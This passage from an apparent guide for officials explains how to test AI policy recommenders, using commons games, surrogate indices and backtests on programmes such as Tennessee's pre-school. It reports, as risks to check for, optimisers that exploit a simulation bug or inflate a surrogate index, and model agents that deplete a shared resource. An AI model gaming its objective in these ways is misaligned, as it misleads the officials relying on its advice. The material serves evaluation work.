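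Unequal power can keep agents from preserving a shared resource even when it isn't scarce. In Borah's games, GPT-5 and o3 preserved the resource in all five runs when four agents had equal rights. When one agent moved last and could take everything left, GPT-5 failed in all five runs and o3 in three, while the older GPT-4o succeeded in all five. If one water company in a region can outpump everyone else, the region's simulation should include that company.

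None of these three papers tested the largest models available by October 2026. They also had models act as resource users, who may be more selfish than an adviser. An official can adapt the test by asking the department's own model to set the yearly pumping limit for the whole region, with the aquifer first stable and then shrinking.

### A company that did well until the market fell

A recommender can also fail late in a simulation because it left no room to cope with a shock. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) describes an experiment in which 344 participants played a business game modelled on the car industry. According to heise online's *AI as boss*, the participants were students from Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank. Each player ran a virtual carmaker year by year, trying to raise its market value without being fired by a virtual board. GPT-4o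 also played, and the researchers compared it with the two best students and the two best managers.

GPT-4o beat the people on almost every measure, with strong results on profit and market share. Then the game introduced a slump like the one during the Covid-19 pandemic. GPT-4o had pushed growth and profit as hard as it could, and the managers had played just as aggressively. The board dismissed both sooner than it dismissed the students, the best of whom had grown more carefully and kept more room to adapt.

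This is weak evidence about public policy. The study used a business game and one model from 2024, and one of the researchers founded the firm that designed the game. Picking the best four people out of 344 also overstates human performance, since some of those four were probably lucky. Still, the managers' results suggest that this kind of short-termism isn't unique to AI.

The experiment shows why the timing of a shock matters. If the game had ended a year before the slump, GPT-4o would have looked like the best chief executive. To test the effect of timing, an official can simulate the same drought in year 3, year 8 and year 15, since Programme A has more water to fall back on in year 3 than in year 8.

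### Choosing a policy that holds up in several futures

Nobody knows which shocks will come, so a single simulated future is a weak basis for a decision. Researchers at RAND developed *robust decision making*, which involves running each policy through many plausible futures to find a policy that does acceptably in most of them.

One way to compare the results is to calculate each policy's regret, its shortfall from the best available option, in each future. Suppose the hydrologist is unsure how fast the farming region's aquifer refills. Programme A still brings in €100 million over the first ten years. After that, it might add €8 million or €5 million a year, or lose the €4 million a year assumed so far. Programme B earns the same in every case. The table shows totals over 40 years in millions of euros.

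| Future | A: income | B: income | A: regret | B: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aquifer refills fast | 340 | 182 | 0 | 158 |
| Aquifer refills slowly | 250 | 182 | 0 | 68 |
| Aquifer falls as forecast | −20 | 182 | 202 | 0 |
| Average income | 190 | 182 | | |
| Largest regret | | | 202 | 158 |

If the three futures are equally likely, A has the better average. But A's largest regret is €202 million and B's is €158 million, so a region that wants to limit its worst mistake would choose B. Nobody has measured the probabilities of these futures, and if the chance of the aquifer falling were above about 36%, with the other two futures equally likely, B would have the better average too.

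Regret has weaknesses too. It does not account for how likely each future is, so one far-fetched future can determine the result. It also depends on which options are compared. Suppose someone adds a programme that would earn €420 million if the aquifer refills fast and lose €300 million if it falls. B's largest regret rises to €238 million, while A's stays at €202 million. The region would then switch from B to A because of a programme it does not intend to adopt.

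Robust decision making therefore uses the simulations to improve the options as well as rank them. A does badly only if the aquifer falls, so the region could adopt A with a rule that ends the subsidy after year 5 if the water has dropped halfway to the well intakes. If the aquifer fell, A would then earn €50 million and avoid the later losses. Its largest regret would be €132 million, lower than B's in the original comparison.

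### When the simulation itself is wrong

That calculation assumes farmers who have bought pumps and planted water-intensive crops will go back to their old habits when the subsidy ends. They may not, and they may also have pumped more than expected during the subsidy.

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a general version of this point, now known as the *Lucas critique*. A model built on how people behaved under one policy can fail when the policy changes, because people change their behaviour in response. Suppose the simulation assumes 20 million cubic metres of extra pumping a year because farmers responded that way to a brief fall in electricity prices. With a lasting subsidy, they might switch crops and pump an extra 40 million. The water would then reach the intakes in year 5.

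Accurate forecasts for ordinary years, such as the Economic World Model's forecast for 2024, do not rule out this problem. A better check uses a past policy change. The official asks the simulation's builders to predict how farmers would react to an earlier subsidy, using only data from before it began, and then compare the prediction with what the farmers did. If there is no suitable case, the official can halve and double the assumed response and see whether the ranking changes.

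Some simulations use language models to play the people, which adds another source of error. In one test by Rehm, under the worst scarcity, agents facing their own removal cast 91% of their votes in favour of it when a note stressed duty to the community, but only 2.5% when the note stressed self-interest. A simulated farmer's response to a subsidy may be just as sensitive to wording, so the official should try different wordings of the simulated farmers' instructions and compare the results with surveys of real farmers.

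An optimiser can also exploit mistakes in the simulation. Suppose the program resets any negative amount of groundwater to zero. If the aquifer holds 30 million cubic metres and a plan pumps 50 million, the program gives the farms all 50 million, including 20 million that don't exist, and then records the aquifer as empty. A human planner would probably never try this, but an optimiser that tests thousands of plans may well find it and then recommend overpumping every year.

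A balance check catches this error. In every simulated year, the water entering the aquifer minus the water leaving it must equal the change in the amount stored. Rehm's software applies a similar rule to money, rejecting any proposed law whose transfers do not add up to zero.

A water balance will not reveal that a simulated aquifer refills too fast, because the sums still add up. To catch this kind of error, the official can change the uncertain numbers slightly and rerun the winning policy, or try it in a simulation built by other people from different data. A plan that exploits an error will often lose its advantage when the details change. But if both simulations assume that farmers never switch crops, agreement between them proves little. So it is worth asking both a hydrologist and a local farmer to read through the winning run year by year, since the farmer is more likely to notice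 that nobody would keep planting wheat once water was that cheap.

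## Estimate late effects from early results

Simulating a policy requires equations for how its effects unfold. Hydrologists can supply them for an aquifer, but nobody has an equation that predicts how a preschool place will affect earnings at age 40. For policies like preschool, statisticians can use older records to estimate how people's early results predicted their later ones, then apply that relationship to a new policy's early results.

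Early outcomes used to estimate late effects are called surrogates. For example, doctors often judge a cancer drug by tumour size because survival takes years to observe. The choice of surrogates can determine which policy looks best, even when everyone agrees on the late outcome that matters.

### Two schemes for jobseekers

Suppose a ministry wants to raise people's yearly earnings ten years from now. It has tried two schemes for a year, comparing each with a group that got neither. The job-search scheme finds people work quickly and raises their first-year earnings by €1,000 on average. The training scheme keeps people in a classroom, so it lowers first-year earnings by €500, but it gives 40% of them a qualification they would not otherwise have had.

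The ministry also has records of people who were unemployed fifteen years ago. Among them, each extra euro of first-year earnings is associated with €0.80 more in annual earnings a decade later, and a qualification is associated with €4,000 more.

| | Job search | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on first-year earnings | +€1,000 | −€500 |
| People who gain a qualification | 0% | 40% |
| Late effect predicted from earnings | +€800 | −€400 |
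| Late effect predicted from qualifications | €0 | +€1,600 |
| Late effect predicted from both | +€800 | +€1,200 |

A recommender that uses only earnings as a surrogate will choose job search, while one that uses both will choose training. (The example keeps the figure of 0.8 in both versions. In real records, leaving out qualifications would usually change it too.)

Training ranks first only if a qualification is worth more than €3,000 a year. The estimate of that value comes from people who qualified fifteen years ago, in a different labour market.

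### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) turns this calculation into a general method that combines two sets of data. The new trial shows who received the policy (W) and everyone's early outcomes (S), but the late outcome (Y) has not happened yet. The older records contain both early and late outcomes, but need not show who received which policy. Both sets include characteristics people had beforehand (X), such as age and past earnings.

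The statistician first uses the older records to predict the late outcome from the early ones:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This is the average late outcome of people with early outcomes s and characteristics x, and Athey and colleagues call it the surrogate index. The statistician then calculates the index for everyone in the new trial. If a lottery decided who received the policy, the policy's estimated late effect is the average index in the policy group minus the average in the comparison group. When the relationship is a straight line, this gives the same result as the multiplication in the table above.

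The estimate is right on average if three assumptions hold. Here, ⊥ means "is independent of", Y(1) and S(1) are a person's outcomes with the policy, Y(0) and S(0) are their outcomes without it, and P shows whether the person is in the trial or the older records.

| Assumption | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | Among people in the trial with the same characteristics, chance decided who got the policy | W ⊥ Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1), given X |
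| Surrogacy | For people in the trial whose early outcomes are known, knowing who got the policy does not help to predict the late outcome | W ⊥ Y, given S and X |
| Comparability | The same early outcomes predict the same late outcome in the trial and in the older records | P ⊥ Y, given S and X |

A lottery guarantees the first assumption. The other two are harder to defend, and Athey and colleagues prove that they cannot be tested with these two sets of data. Until late outcomes arrive, an official has to judge by argument whether they hold.

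Adding surrogates can strengthen the argument. If schooling raises wages by improving mathematics, language and social skills, a mathematics test measures only one of the three. Two imperfect tests of the same skill are also usually better than one.

### A job-training trial with nine years of results

Athey and colleagues tested the method on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a 1980s Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, a lottery had assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group, and researchers had followed them for 36 quarters. Over those nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

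Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's late results and tried to estimate them from the early ones. They built the index from the records of 13,725 people in three other California locations, using early employment, earnings and welfare payments as surrogates. They also calculated a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

| Quarters of early data | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
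|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the true effect, while the naive estimate was almost twice as large. Riverside had urged people to take any job they could find, and the early gains faded. For quarterly earnings, the true effect was $249, the index gave $239 and the naive estimate was $327. With only one quarter of data, however, the index would have badly underestimated the programme's effect.

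The test was favourable because the older records came from the same programme in the same state, and the nine-year average includes the six quarters already observed. Even so, comparability failed. Among people with the same characteristics and six-quarter results, those in Riverside later worked about 1.1 points less than those elsewhere, too large a gap to be chance. The index could still do well because an error that is the same for everyone cancels out when the statistician subtracts the comparison group.

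The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Without surrogacy, the six-quarter data would have been compatible with any effect on employment from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Without comparability, the range would have been −7.6 to +19.4 points.

### How the estimate goes wrong

A policy may affect the late outcome without acting through the surrogates. Suppose the job-search scheme raises first-year earnings by steering people into night shifts, which damage their health and cost them €300 a year a decade later. The index still predicts +€800, but the true effect is +€500.

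If the damage costs €1,000 a year, the true effect is −€200. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*, in which a policy improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome it stands for.

In the best-known medical case, many doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs to suppress frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack, because patients who had them were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, on patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. The drugs improved the surrogate, the frequency of extra beats, but more than doubled the death rate.

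*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower reversal at Facebook. For a random group of users, the company weakened the part of its ranking system that demotes low-quality posts such as clickbait. After a month these users were more active than other users by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

Hidden differences between people can also bias the estimate. In the ministry's records, people who gained a qualification may have been more determined to begin with and would have earned more anyway. If that explains half of the €4,000, training is worth only €400 a year and job search is the better choice. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this kind of confounding makes estimates too high. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version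 of the method for cases where researchers can't observe these differences.

The old relationship may also stop holding because someone acts on it. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company whose users tend to be active on day 60 if they are active on day 7. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 goes up but no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before. An optimiser told to maximise a surrogate index will likewise look for policies that raise the index, whether or not they improve the late outcome. For instance, it might find the cheapest course that counts as a qualification.

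### Surrogates for the two farm programmes

To choose surrogates, an official can ask what causes each late effect and what would change first. Under Programme A, late income falls because groundwater falls, and the region can measure groundwater in year 3. Under Programme B, late income rises because the soil improves, which a laboratory can detect before it shows in the harvest. The table predicts yearly farm income after year 10, in millions of euros, using invented examples of relationships from older farm schemes.

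| Surrogate in year 3 | Effect on late income | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm income (+10 for A, −1 for B) | 0.5 per euro | +5 | −0.5 |
| Groundwater (60 million cubic metres lost under A) | −0.15 per million cubic metres lost | −9 | 0 |
| Organic matter in soil (up 0.1 percentage points under B) | +5.5 per 0.1 points | 0 | +5.5 |
| Total | | −4 | +5 |

If the official used income as the only surrogate, the forecast would be 5 for A and −0.5 for B. Adding groundwater corrects the forecast for A, but B still appears to lose money until the official also includes the soil.

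The figure for groundwater needs particular care. If none of the older schemes drew the water down to the well intakes, where the losses begin, their records would show almost no link between groundwater and income, and the index would miss the loss.

### Allowing for effects that bypass the surrogates

Saito and colleagues developed a method that does not need surrogacy to hold. It is a form of *off-policy evaluation*, which means using records made under an old decision rule to estimate how well a new one would do. Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, call it LOPE and split the expected late result into two parts:

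q(x, a, s) = g(x, s) + h(x, a, s)

Here a is the action someone received, such as a particular course. The first part, g, is what the early outcomes predict. The second, h, is the difference the action makes among people with the same early outcomes. The surrogate index assumes h is zero.

LOPE estimates the value of the new rule by averaging this quantity over the old records:

w × (r − ĥ) + ĥ_new

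Here, r is the recorded late result, and ĥ is a model's estimate of the part of r due to the action. The weight w is the probability of the person's early outcomes under the new rule, divided by the probability of those same outcomes under the old rule. Weighting by w makes the old records resemble those the new rule would produce. The last term adds back the average of ĥ for the actions the new rule would choose.

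Suppose an employment office sends half its jobseekers to a workshop course and half to an online one. 40% of those in the workshop earn a qualification and none of those online do, so 20% of all jobseekers qualify. A recommender proposes sending three-quarters to the workshop, so 30% would qualify. LOPE gives each old record with a qualification a weight of 30/20 = 1.5 and each record without one a weight of 70/80 = 0.875. If a qualification adds €4,000 a year, the reweighted average of late earnings is €400 higher than the original.

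Now suppose the workshop also introduces people to employers, which adds €1,000 a year whether or not they qualify. A quarter of all jobseekers move to the workshop, so this adds another €250, for a total of €650. An index based only on qualifications would give about €460.

LOPE's estimates are right on average if the weights are accurate and either surrogacy holds or the model correctly estimates the differences between actions for people with the same early outcomes. The old records must also include every action the new rule might choose, so the method suits a proposal to reassign people among existing courses but cannot evaluate a course that nobody has taken.

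In simulated data that moderately violated surrogacy, LOPE's mean squared error with 1,000 records was 71% lower than that of a method relying on surrogacy. With 200 records, it was 36% lower than that of a standard method that ignores early outcomes. Saito and colleagues then used data from about four million users of a music-streaming service, who had each received one of three recommendation rules. When predicting week 3 streams from week 1 behaviour, LOPE had 10% to 16% lower error than the surrogacy-based method. The improvement is useful, but the long-term outcome in this test was measured at only three weeks. LOPE still assumes that the relationship between early and late results stays the same.

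### Policies that keep acting

A training course ends before anyone measures its early results, while a pumping subsidy continues and affects farmers in year 8 in ways that no measurement from year 3 can fully capture. Officials may also adjust the subsidy over time, so the ministry needs to evaluate the whole sequence of decisions.

For such cases, *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (Nam, Nie and colleagues, 2024) replaces surrogacy with the weaker assumption that, among people with the same early history, expected later results are the same under the new decision rule as under the old one. In the paper's example, an old treatment helps 50% of patients and a new one helps 70%. More patients recover early with the new treatment, but those who recover do equally well afterward with either, as long as treatment continues. The assumption would probably fail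 if a government planned to stop the new scheme in year 3 while the old one had kept going.

The method predicts a new rule's total result from its early history, using full records of the old rule and short records of the new one. One version also corrects the prediction for its average error on old cases that resemble the new ones.

They tested it in simulators of HIV and sepsis treatment, after observing a tenth of the full period. The paper labels its results as mean squared errors, but their size suggests that they are unsquared errors in the units of the outcome. If so, the HIV result is modest. The new rule's true value was 404.9, and the method's four versions were off by 51 to 67, compared with 68 both for LOPE and for assuming that the new rule would do as well as the old one. The sepsis result is much better, with errors of 0.03 to 0.04, compared with 0.14 for LOPE and 0.17 for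 assuming no change.

Both tests used simulated patients, but a test on real batteries shows what can happen when the older records are unrepresentative. *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (Nam, Chandak and Brunskill, 2024) used the first five discharge cycles to predict whether a battery would have a long or a short life. A model trained on 41 batteries was right 86.7% of the time. When the researchers trained it on only the 24 that had lasted less than 700 cycles, its accuracy fell to 26.5%, worse than random guessing. A second method, which learned a general discharge curve and adjusted it to each new battery, was right 74.6% of the time in both cases.

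The same could happen to a ministry whose records come only from wet decades or economic booms. Before using an index, the official should check that the older records include cases with early results like the new policy's.

### How well early results predict late ones in real experiments

Technology companies have the most evidence, because they can try a change on a random group of users and keep measuring. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,098 changes that Netflix had tested. It used the first 14 days to predict the average outcome over 63 days, then compared the conclusions with those from the full 63 days.

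According to the paper, the index and the full data agreed on about 95% of the changes. That is less impressive than it sounds, because always answering "no clear effect" would have matched the full data about 79% of the time. The 95% figure also seems slightly too high. The index found no clear effect for about 86.5% of the changes, compared with 79% in the full data, so the two must have disagreed on at least 7.5%.

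The results for improvements are more informative. Of the changes that looked clearly good on the index, 79% were also clearly good over the full 63 days, and none were clearly harmful. The index detected 65% of the changes that were clearly good over the full period.

Netflix can make up for the missed improvements by running more of the shorter tests. Zhang and colleagues calculate that about 53% more two-week tests would produce the same gains as the two-month tests. A government that reforms its pension system once in a generation cannot do the same. The 63-day average also includes the 14 days used to predict it, and two months is a short time in public policy.

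An index can still be much better than a single early result. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of choosing which customers to target. After the first month, the index's estimates of the effect on revenue were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Targeting based directly on revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing approach.

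Sigerson and colleagues gathered the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought effects seldom change sign between the short and long run. The exceptions they named were changes to the quality of content, aggressive attempts to make money from players of online games, and some pricing experiments. They also agreed that published accounts probably overstate reversals, because reversals are more interesting to read about.

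There is also a bias in the other direction. Companies usually stop experiments with bad early results, so they have few long records of changes that start badly. A ministry that cancels unpopular programmes after two years will likewise have few records of programmes like Programme B, which loses money for three years before it pays off. An index built from the ministry's records could not predict that such programmes recover.

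The experts preferred to learn the relationship between early and late results from past experiments, because ordinary records mix the effect of a surrogate with differences between people. Netflix has enough comparable experiments to do this, but few ministries do. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix used 123 past tests to compare ways of deciding what to launch, and adopted a new early measure as a result.

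### Keep a comparison group and correct the index

The experts' firmest conclusion was that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". A government can run one by using a lottery to decide which people or places to leave out of a programme, then measuring both groups for years. The ministry can put the early results into the index, act on its best estimate now, and check that estimate later.

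Suppose the ministry does this with its two schemes for jobseekers. After ten years, job search has raised yearly earnings by €800, as predicted, but training has raised them by €700 instead of €1,200. The job-search result supports the figure of 0.8 per euro of first-year earnings. If that figure also holds for the training group, their lower first-year earnings reduced their later earnings by €400 a year, so the qualifications must have added €1,100. Since 40% of the group gained a qualification, each one is worth €2,750 a year, less than the €3,000 needed for training to do better than job search. The ministry can use the €2,750 figure in its next decision.

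With only the training trial, the ministry could not have told which of the two figures was wrong. Sigerson and colleagues point out that learning an index from experiments alone takes at least as many long trials as the index has components, which is a good reason to keep the index simple. Even two trials would not show whether qualifications were worth less than expected or training had done some harm that bypassed the surrogates. A third trial, of another scheme that leads to the same qualification, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

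Late results are also noisy. If yearly earnings have a standard deviation of €15,000, comparing two groups of 2,000 people each gives an estimate with a margin of error of about €930. With 10,000 in each group, the margin falls to about €420. An index usually has a much narrower margin, but that margin covers only chance variation in the data and leaves out the risk that the assumptions are wrong, so it doesn't by itself make the index more reliable.

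Chance can also create a false link between early and late effects. If a lottery happens to put more capable people in the policy group, their early and late earnings will both be higher, even if the policy does nothing. Across many small trials, this makes the surrogate seem to predict the late outcome. Statisticians can avoid this by randomly splitting each trial's participants into two halves and measuring the early effect in one and the late effect in the other.

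Keeping people out of a programme for years puts them at a disadvantage, especially if the programme works. It is easiest to justify when there isn't enough money for everyone. The employment office with 1,000 places and 10,000 applicants has to turn most people away anyway, and could fill some of the places by lottery. When a government introduces a programme in stages, it can decide by lottery which groups join first, although the comparison ends when the last group joins.

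The problem is harder in the farming region, where pumping by farms in Programme A also lowers the water for the comparison group if the two groups share an aquifer. Both groups then lose income, so the difference between them understates the damage. Evaluators would need to compare areas with separate aquifers, and the region may have only a handful.

The ministry should decide before the programme starts who will collect the late data and when, because the people who launched it may have left by year 10. It should also record every change to the programme. Otherwise, if the subsidy doubles in year 4, nobody will know which version the year-10 results describe.

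## Test the recommender on policies whose late results are known

An official considering a recommendation can't wait ten years for a comparison group's results. But some governments ran such comparisons long ago, and the late results are now available, so the official can use them to backtest the recommender. The most revealing cases are programmes whose early results were good and late results were bad, or the reverse.

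### Three programmes whose results changed

Tennessee pays for a year of pre-school for four-year-olds from low-income families. In 2009 and 2010, 79 pre-school sites had more applicants than places, so lotteries decided who got an offer and who went on a waiting list. *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) used those lotteries to compare 2,990 children.

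At the end of the pre-school year, the children who had attended were ahead of the other children, especially in literacy. Most of that lead was gone by the end of kindergarten. In third grade, the children who had attended scored lower than the others on state tests in maths and science. In sixth grade, they scored lower in reading, maths and science, by wider margins. They had also broken school rules more often, and 11.7% of them had a special education plan, compared with 8.4% of the others.

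The special education gap may partly reflect earlier screening, because most of the pre-schools were in elementary schools and children who get a plan tend to keep it. The reversal in test scores is harder to explain. The early lead was measured in a smaller group of 1,076 children whose parents had agreed to extra testing, but that group also did worse in sixth grade. The programme met nine of ten national quality standards, and Durkin and colleagues found nothing distinctive about it that would explain the reversal.

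Moving to Opportunity, a US government experiment, showed gains in earnings only in its later results. Between 1994 and 1998 it enrolled 4,604 families living in public housing in poor areas of five cities. A lottery offered some of them a housing voucher usable only in a low-poverty area, and about half of those families used it. Evaluators found no clear gain in the parents' earnings, either after about five years or after 10 to 15. In 2016 the economists Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz published results from the children's tax records. Children who had moved with this voucher before they were 13 earned about $3,500 a year, or 31%, more in their mid-twenties. Children who were older when they moved did not gain, and may have lost slightly.

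A recommender that considered only parents' earnings would have missed this benefit over any time horizon, because the children were the ones who gained. In the early years, they had no earnings to measure.

Uganda's Youth Opportunities Programme gave money to groups of young adults in the country's north who wanted to learn a trade and buy tools. In 2008, a lottery chose which of 535 groups would get grants of about $400 per member. Christopher Blattman, Nathan Fiala and Sebastian Martinez found that after four years the grants had raised earnings by 38%. After nine years the groups without grants had caught up, and earnings no longer clearly differed, although people who got the grants still owned more assets and did more skilled work.

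That late result doesn't mean the grants failed. If a €400 grant raised someone's income by €100 a year for six years and by nothing afterwards, it would have brought in €600, yet a survey in year nine would find no effect. The late score for income should therefore use the total gain up to the late date. For test scores, it should use only the sixth-grade result, because having been ahead at five does little to help a child who can't follow the maths lesson in sixth grade.

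### Freeze the evidence at the decision date

To turn one of these programmes into a test case, the official writes a file containing only what an adviser could have read on the decision date. This excludes results that had been measured but not yet published. Tennessee's researchers, for example, tested the first children in 2010 but did not report on the trial until 2013, so an adviser in 2011 could not have used their findings.

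The choice of date also changes what the case tests. In 2005, Tennessee's legislature passed the law creating the programme (Vanderbilt University, *Latest pre-K program findings renew questions*, 2022). A file from that year would contain no results from the trial, but it would include encouraging ones from Perry Preschool and Abecedarian, two small, intensive American programmes whose participants did better as adults. It would therefore test whether a recommender generalises too freely from small projects. A file that stops at the first report on the trial would include the children's early lead, so it is a better test of whether a recommender overrates early results.

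The options in the file should be the ones the trial compared, which in this case are funding the pre-school places or not funding them. The trial's results can't be used to score a proposal to hire more kindergarten teachers, because nobody tried that with the children on the waiting list. This makes the test narrower than real advice, which can include other options. For example, after the researchers released disappointing results in 2015, the legislature chose a middle course, a law requiring competitive grants based on quality.

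The official should ask for a recommendation and, in a separate conversation, for a forecast, such as the probability that the children who attended will be ahead in sixth grade. The forecast helps to explain a wrong recommendation. If the recommender forecast that the lead would last, it predicted the late effect wrongly. If it forecast that the children would fall behind but still recommended the programme, it gave the late result little weight, unless there was another reason for the recommendation, such as free childcare that lets parents work.

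### Score each recommendation twice

For each recommendation, the recommender gets one point if it chose the option that did better on the early outcome and a separate point if it chose the option that did better on the late one. The gap is the early score minus the late score.

If the test included only early successes that later failed, a recommender could get a perfect score on late results simply by rejecting every programme that looked promising early. The official therefore also needs cases in which the early and late results agree.

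One candidate is a trial of REDI, an enriched version of the US pre-school programme Head Start. *How a Preschool Intervention Affected High School Outcomes* (Bierman, Heinrichs and colleagues, 2025) followed 356 children from classrooms that a lottery had assigned to REDI or the usual teaching. REDI improved the children's social and emotional skills early on, and they had fewer behaviour problems in high school, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But it had no direct effect on their grades or on whether they graduated on time. The choice of late outcome could therefore change which answer counts as right, so the official has to name that outcome before running the test.

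The Riverside job programme, whose early effect on employment shrank but did not vanish, also qualifies. The table omits costs except for Uganda, where the answer depends on them.

| Programme | Better option on the early outcome | Better option on the late outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's pre-school | Fund it | Don't fund it |
| Moving to Opportunity | Don't fund it (parents' earnings) | Fund it (young children's later earnings) |
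| Uganda's grants | Fund them | Fund them if the total income gained exceeds the cost |
| REDI | Fund it | Fund it (behaviour) |
| Riverside's job programme | Fund it | Fund it |

Suppose the official has collected twelve cases. Four programmes did well early and badly later, two did badly early and well later, four did well throughout and two did badly throughout. The official can use the results and the gap together to tell several kinds of recommender apart.

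| Recommender | Right on the early outcome | Right on the late outcome | Gap | Right when early and late agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the early result | 12 | 6 | +6 | 6 of 6 |
| Rejects every programme | 4 | 6 | −2 | 2 of 6 |
| Always goes against the early result | 0 | 6 | −6 | 0 of 6 |
| Foresees every late result | 6 | 12 | −6 | 6 of 6 |

The top three recommenders have the same late score, although they behave very differently. The gap alone doesn't distinguish a recommender with perfect foresight from one that is blindly contrarian, since it is −6 for both. An official who reports only the late score or only the gap will misjudge some recommenders.

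The gap depends entirely on the cases that reverse. If r of them do, and the recommender sides with the early result in a share p of those, then

gap = r × (2p − 1)

Adding cases that agree leaves this number unchanged, but it makes the late score much harder to get by a simple rule.

A dozen cases can reveal only a strong tendency. If the late results reverse the early ones in six of them, a recommender that chose by coin toss would have about an 11% chance of matching the early result in at least five. With 20 such reversals, it would have only about a 2% chance of matching the early result in at least 15. Running the same case ten times does not help much, because a model that misreads a case tends to misread it every time.

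Even a clear gap should be compared with human advice. Tennessee's reversal surprised many people who had studied pre-schools for years, so missing it does not show that an adviser was short-termist. The official can give the same files to economists who don't know the programmes, or look up what the department advised at the time.

### What the 2026 benchmarks measure

Three benchmarks published in 2026 cover parts of this test, but none scores the same recommendation on both an early and a late outcome.

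In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) asked four language models about 40 policies whose effects researchers had already measured. Most of the questions named a policy and asked whether some outcome would have increased, decreased or stayed about the same without it. Each model answered every question ten times under each of five prompts. The models gave 8,000 answers in total, and 79.6% were correct.

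| Model | All 40 questions | The 26 questions about direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.3% | 94.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.8% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.6% | 51.7% |

The last column, which covers the questions about direction, is the most informative. The correct answer to all 14 other questions was "no", so a program that always printed "no" would have scored 100% on them (the models scored 98.7%). In the questions about direction, the correct answer was never "no significant change", so GPT-4.1's score is close to what random guessing between "increase" and "decrease" would achieve. Three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine got between 63% and 65% of all 40 cases right.

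The benchmark's main finding is that asking the models to reason step by step helped less when a policy's result was counter-intuitive. For example, when Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late. Accuracy on direction questions started at roughly 70% for both obvious and counter-intuitive results. Step-by-step reasoning raised it by 26.7 percentage points for the obvious ones, but by only 13.8 points for the counter-intuitive ones.

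This result is weaker than it may sound. Across all five prompts, the models got 68.2% of the direction questions with obvious answers right and 69% of those with counter-intuitive answers, so surprising results were not harder overall. The author alone decided which cases were counter-intuitive. Three annotators then predicted the results without seeing them, and their agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

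The wording of the questions may also have caused some of the errors. Because the fines increased lateness, the correct answer to "what would have happened without them?" is "decrease". A model that knew the study but reported the effect of the fines would answer "increase" and be marked wrong. Models could make the same mistake on obvious cases, which might explain why they missed so many of those and why spelling out the steps helped. In a backtest, it is safer to ask the recommender directly which option it would choose.

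When the prompt told a model that it was an experienced econometrician, accuracy on direction questions fell from 72% to 53.3%, and most of the errors were answers of "no significant change". An official who normally tells the model to act as an expert should therefore do the same in the backtest. When the prompt mentioned analysts who thought the policy had made no difference, accuracy fell to 34.2%, so one stray opinion in a case file could decide the result.

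Moving to Opportunity is among the 40 policies, but each has a single correct answer. The benchmark can therefore show whether a model gets the direction of a policy's effect right, but not whether it would have given more weight to the early result than the late one.

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) compares predictions about AI governance with what happened, drawing on a collection of 1,233 laws, rules and other official measures. A model has to predict whether a measure will be adopted, which of 34 kinds of stakeholder it will affect, and whether each will gain or lose. The test measures date from 2024 or later, while the main model, a version of GPT-3.5, has a stated training cut-off of September 2021.

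When GPT-3.5 considered all the affected stakeholders together, its F1 score for predicting their gains and losses was 0.77. The score fell to 0.65 when separate copies each played one stakeholder, so giving every interested party its own agent can make a simulation look realistic without making it more accurate. When predicting adoption from the measure alone, the model scored 0.80, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. A simple rule that used only the jurisdiction scored 0.86. Adding a list of the events that led up to each measure raised the model's score to 0.89.

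The benchmark has two gaps as a test of long-term advice. Annotators used documents and other published evidence to work out who gained and who lost, without the control group that a trial would provide. Also, the effects that policy measures from 2024 will have in 2040 are not yet known.

The third benchmark, PubRec-Bench, comes closest to the everyday work of drafting recommendations. Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*. They collected 110 British and American reports on services such as care homes, foster care and child protection, gave language models the evidence from each report and asked for recommendations. Experts rated a sample written by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The recommendations scored about 2.8 on a 1-to-3 scale for fluency and for relevance to the evidence, and the experts considered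 about 60% of them practical enough to act on.

Nobody checked whether any of the recommendations would have made a child safer. The experts also scored how closely each one matched the recommendation in the original report, but the benchmark doesn't record whether the original recommendation worked. A well-written proposal to expand Tennessee's pre-schools, based on the first test results, could have scored highly on every measure.

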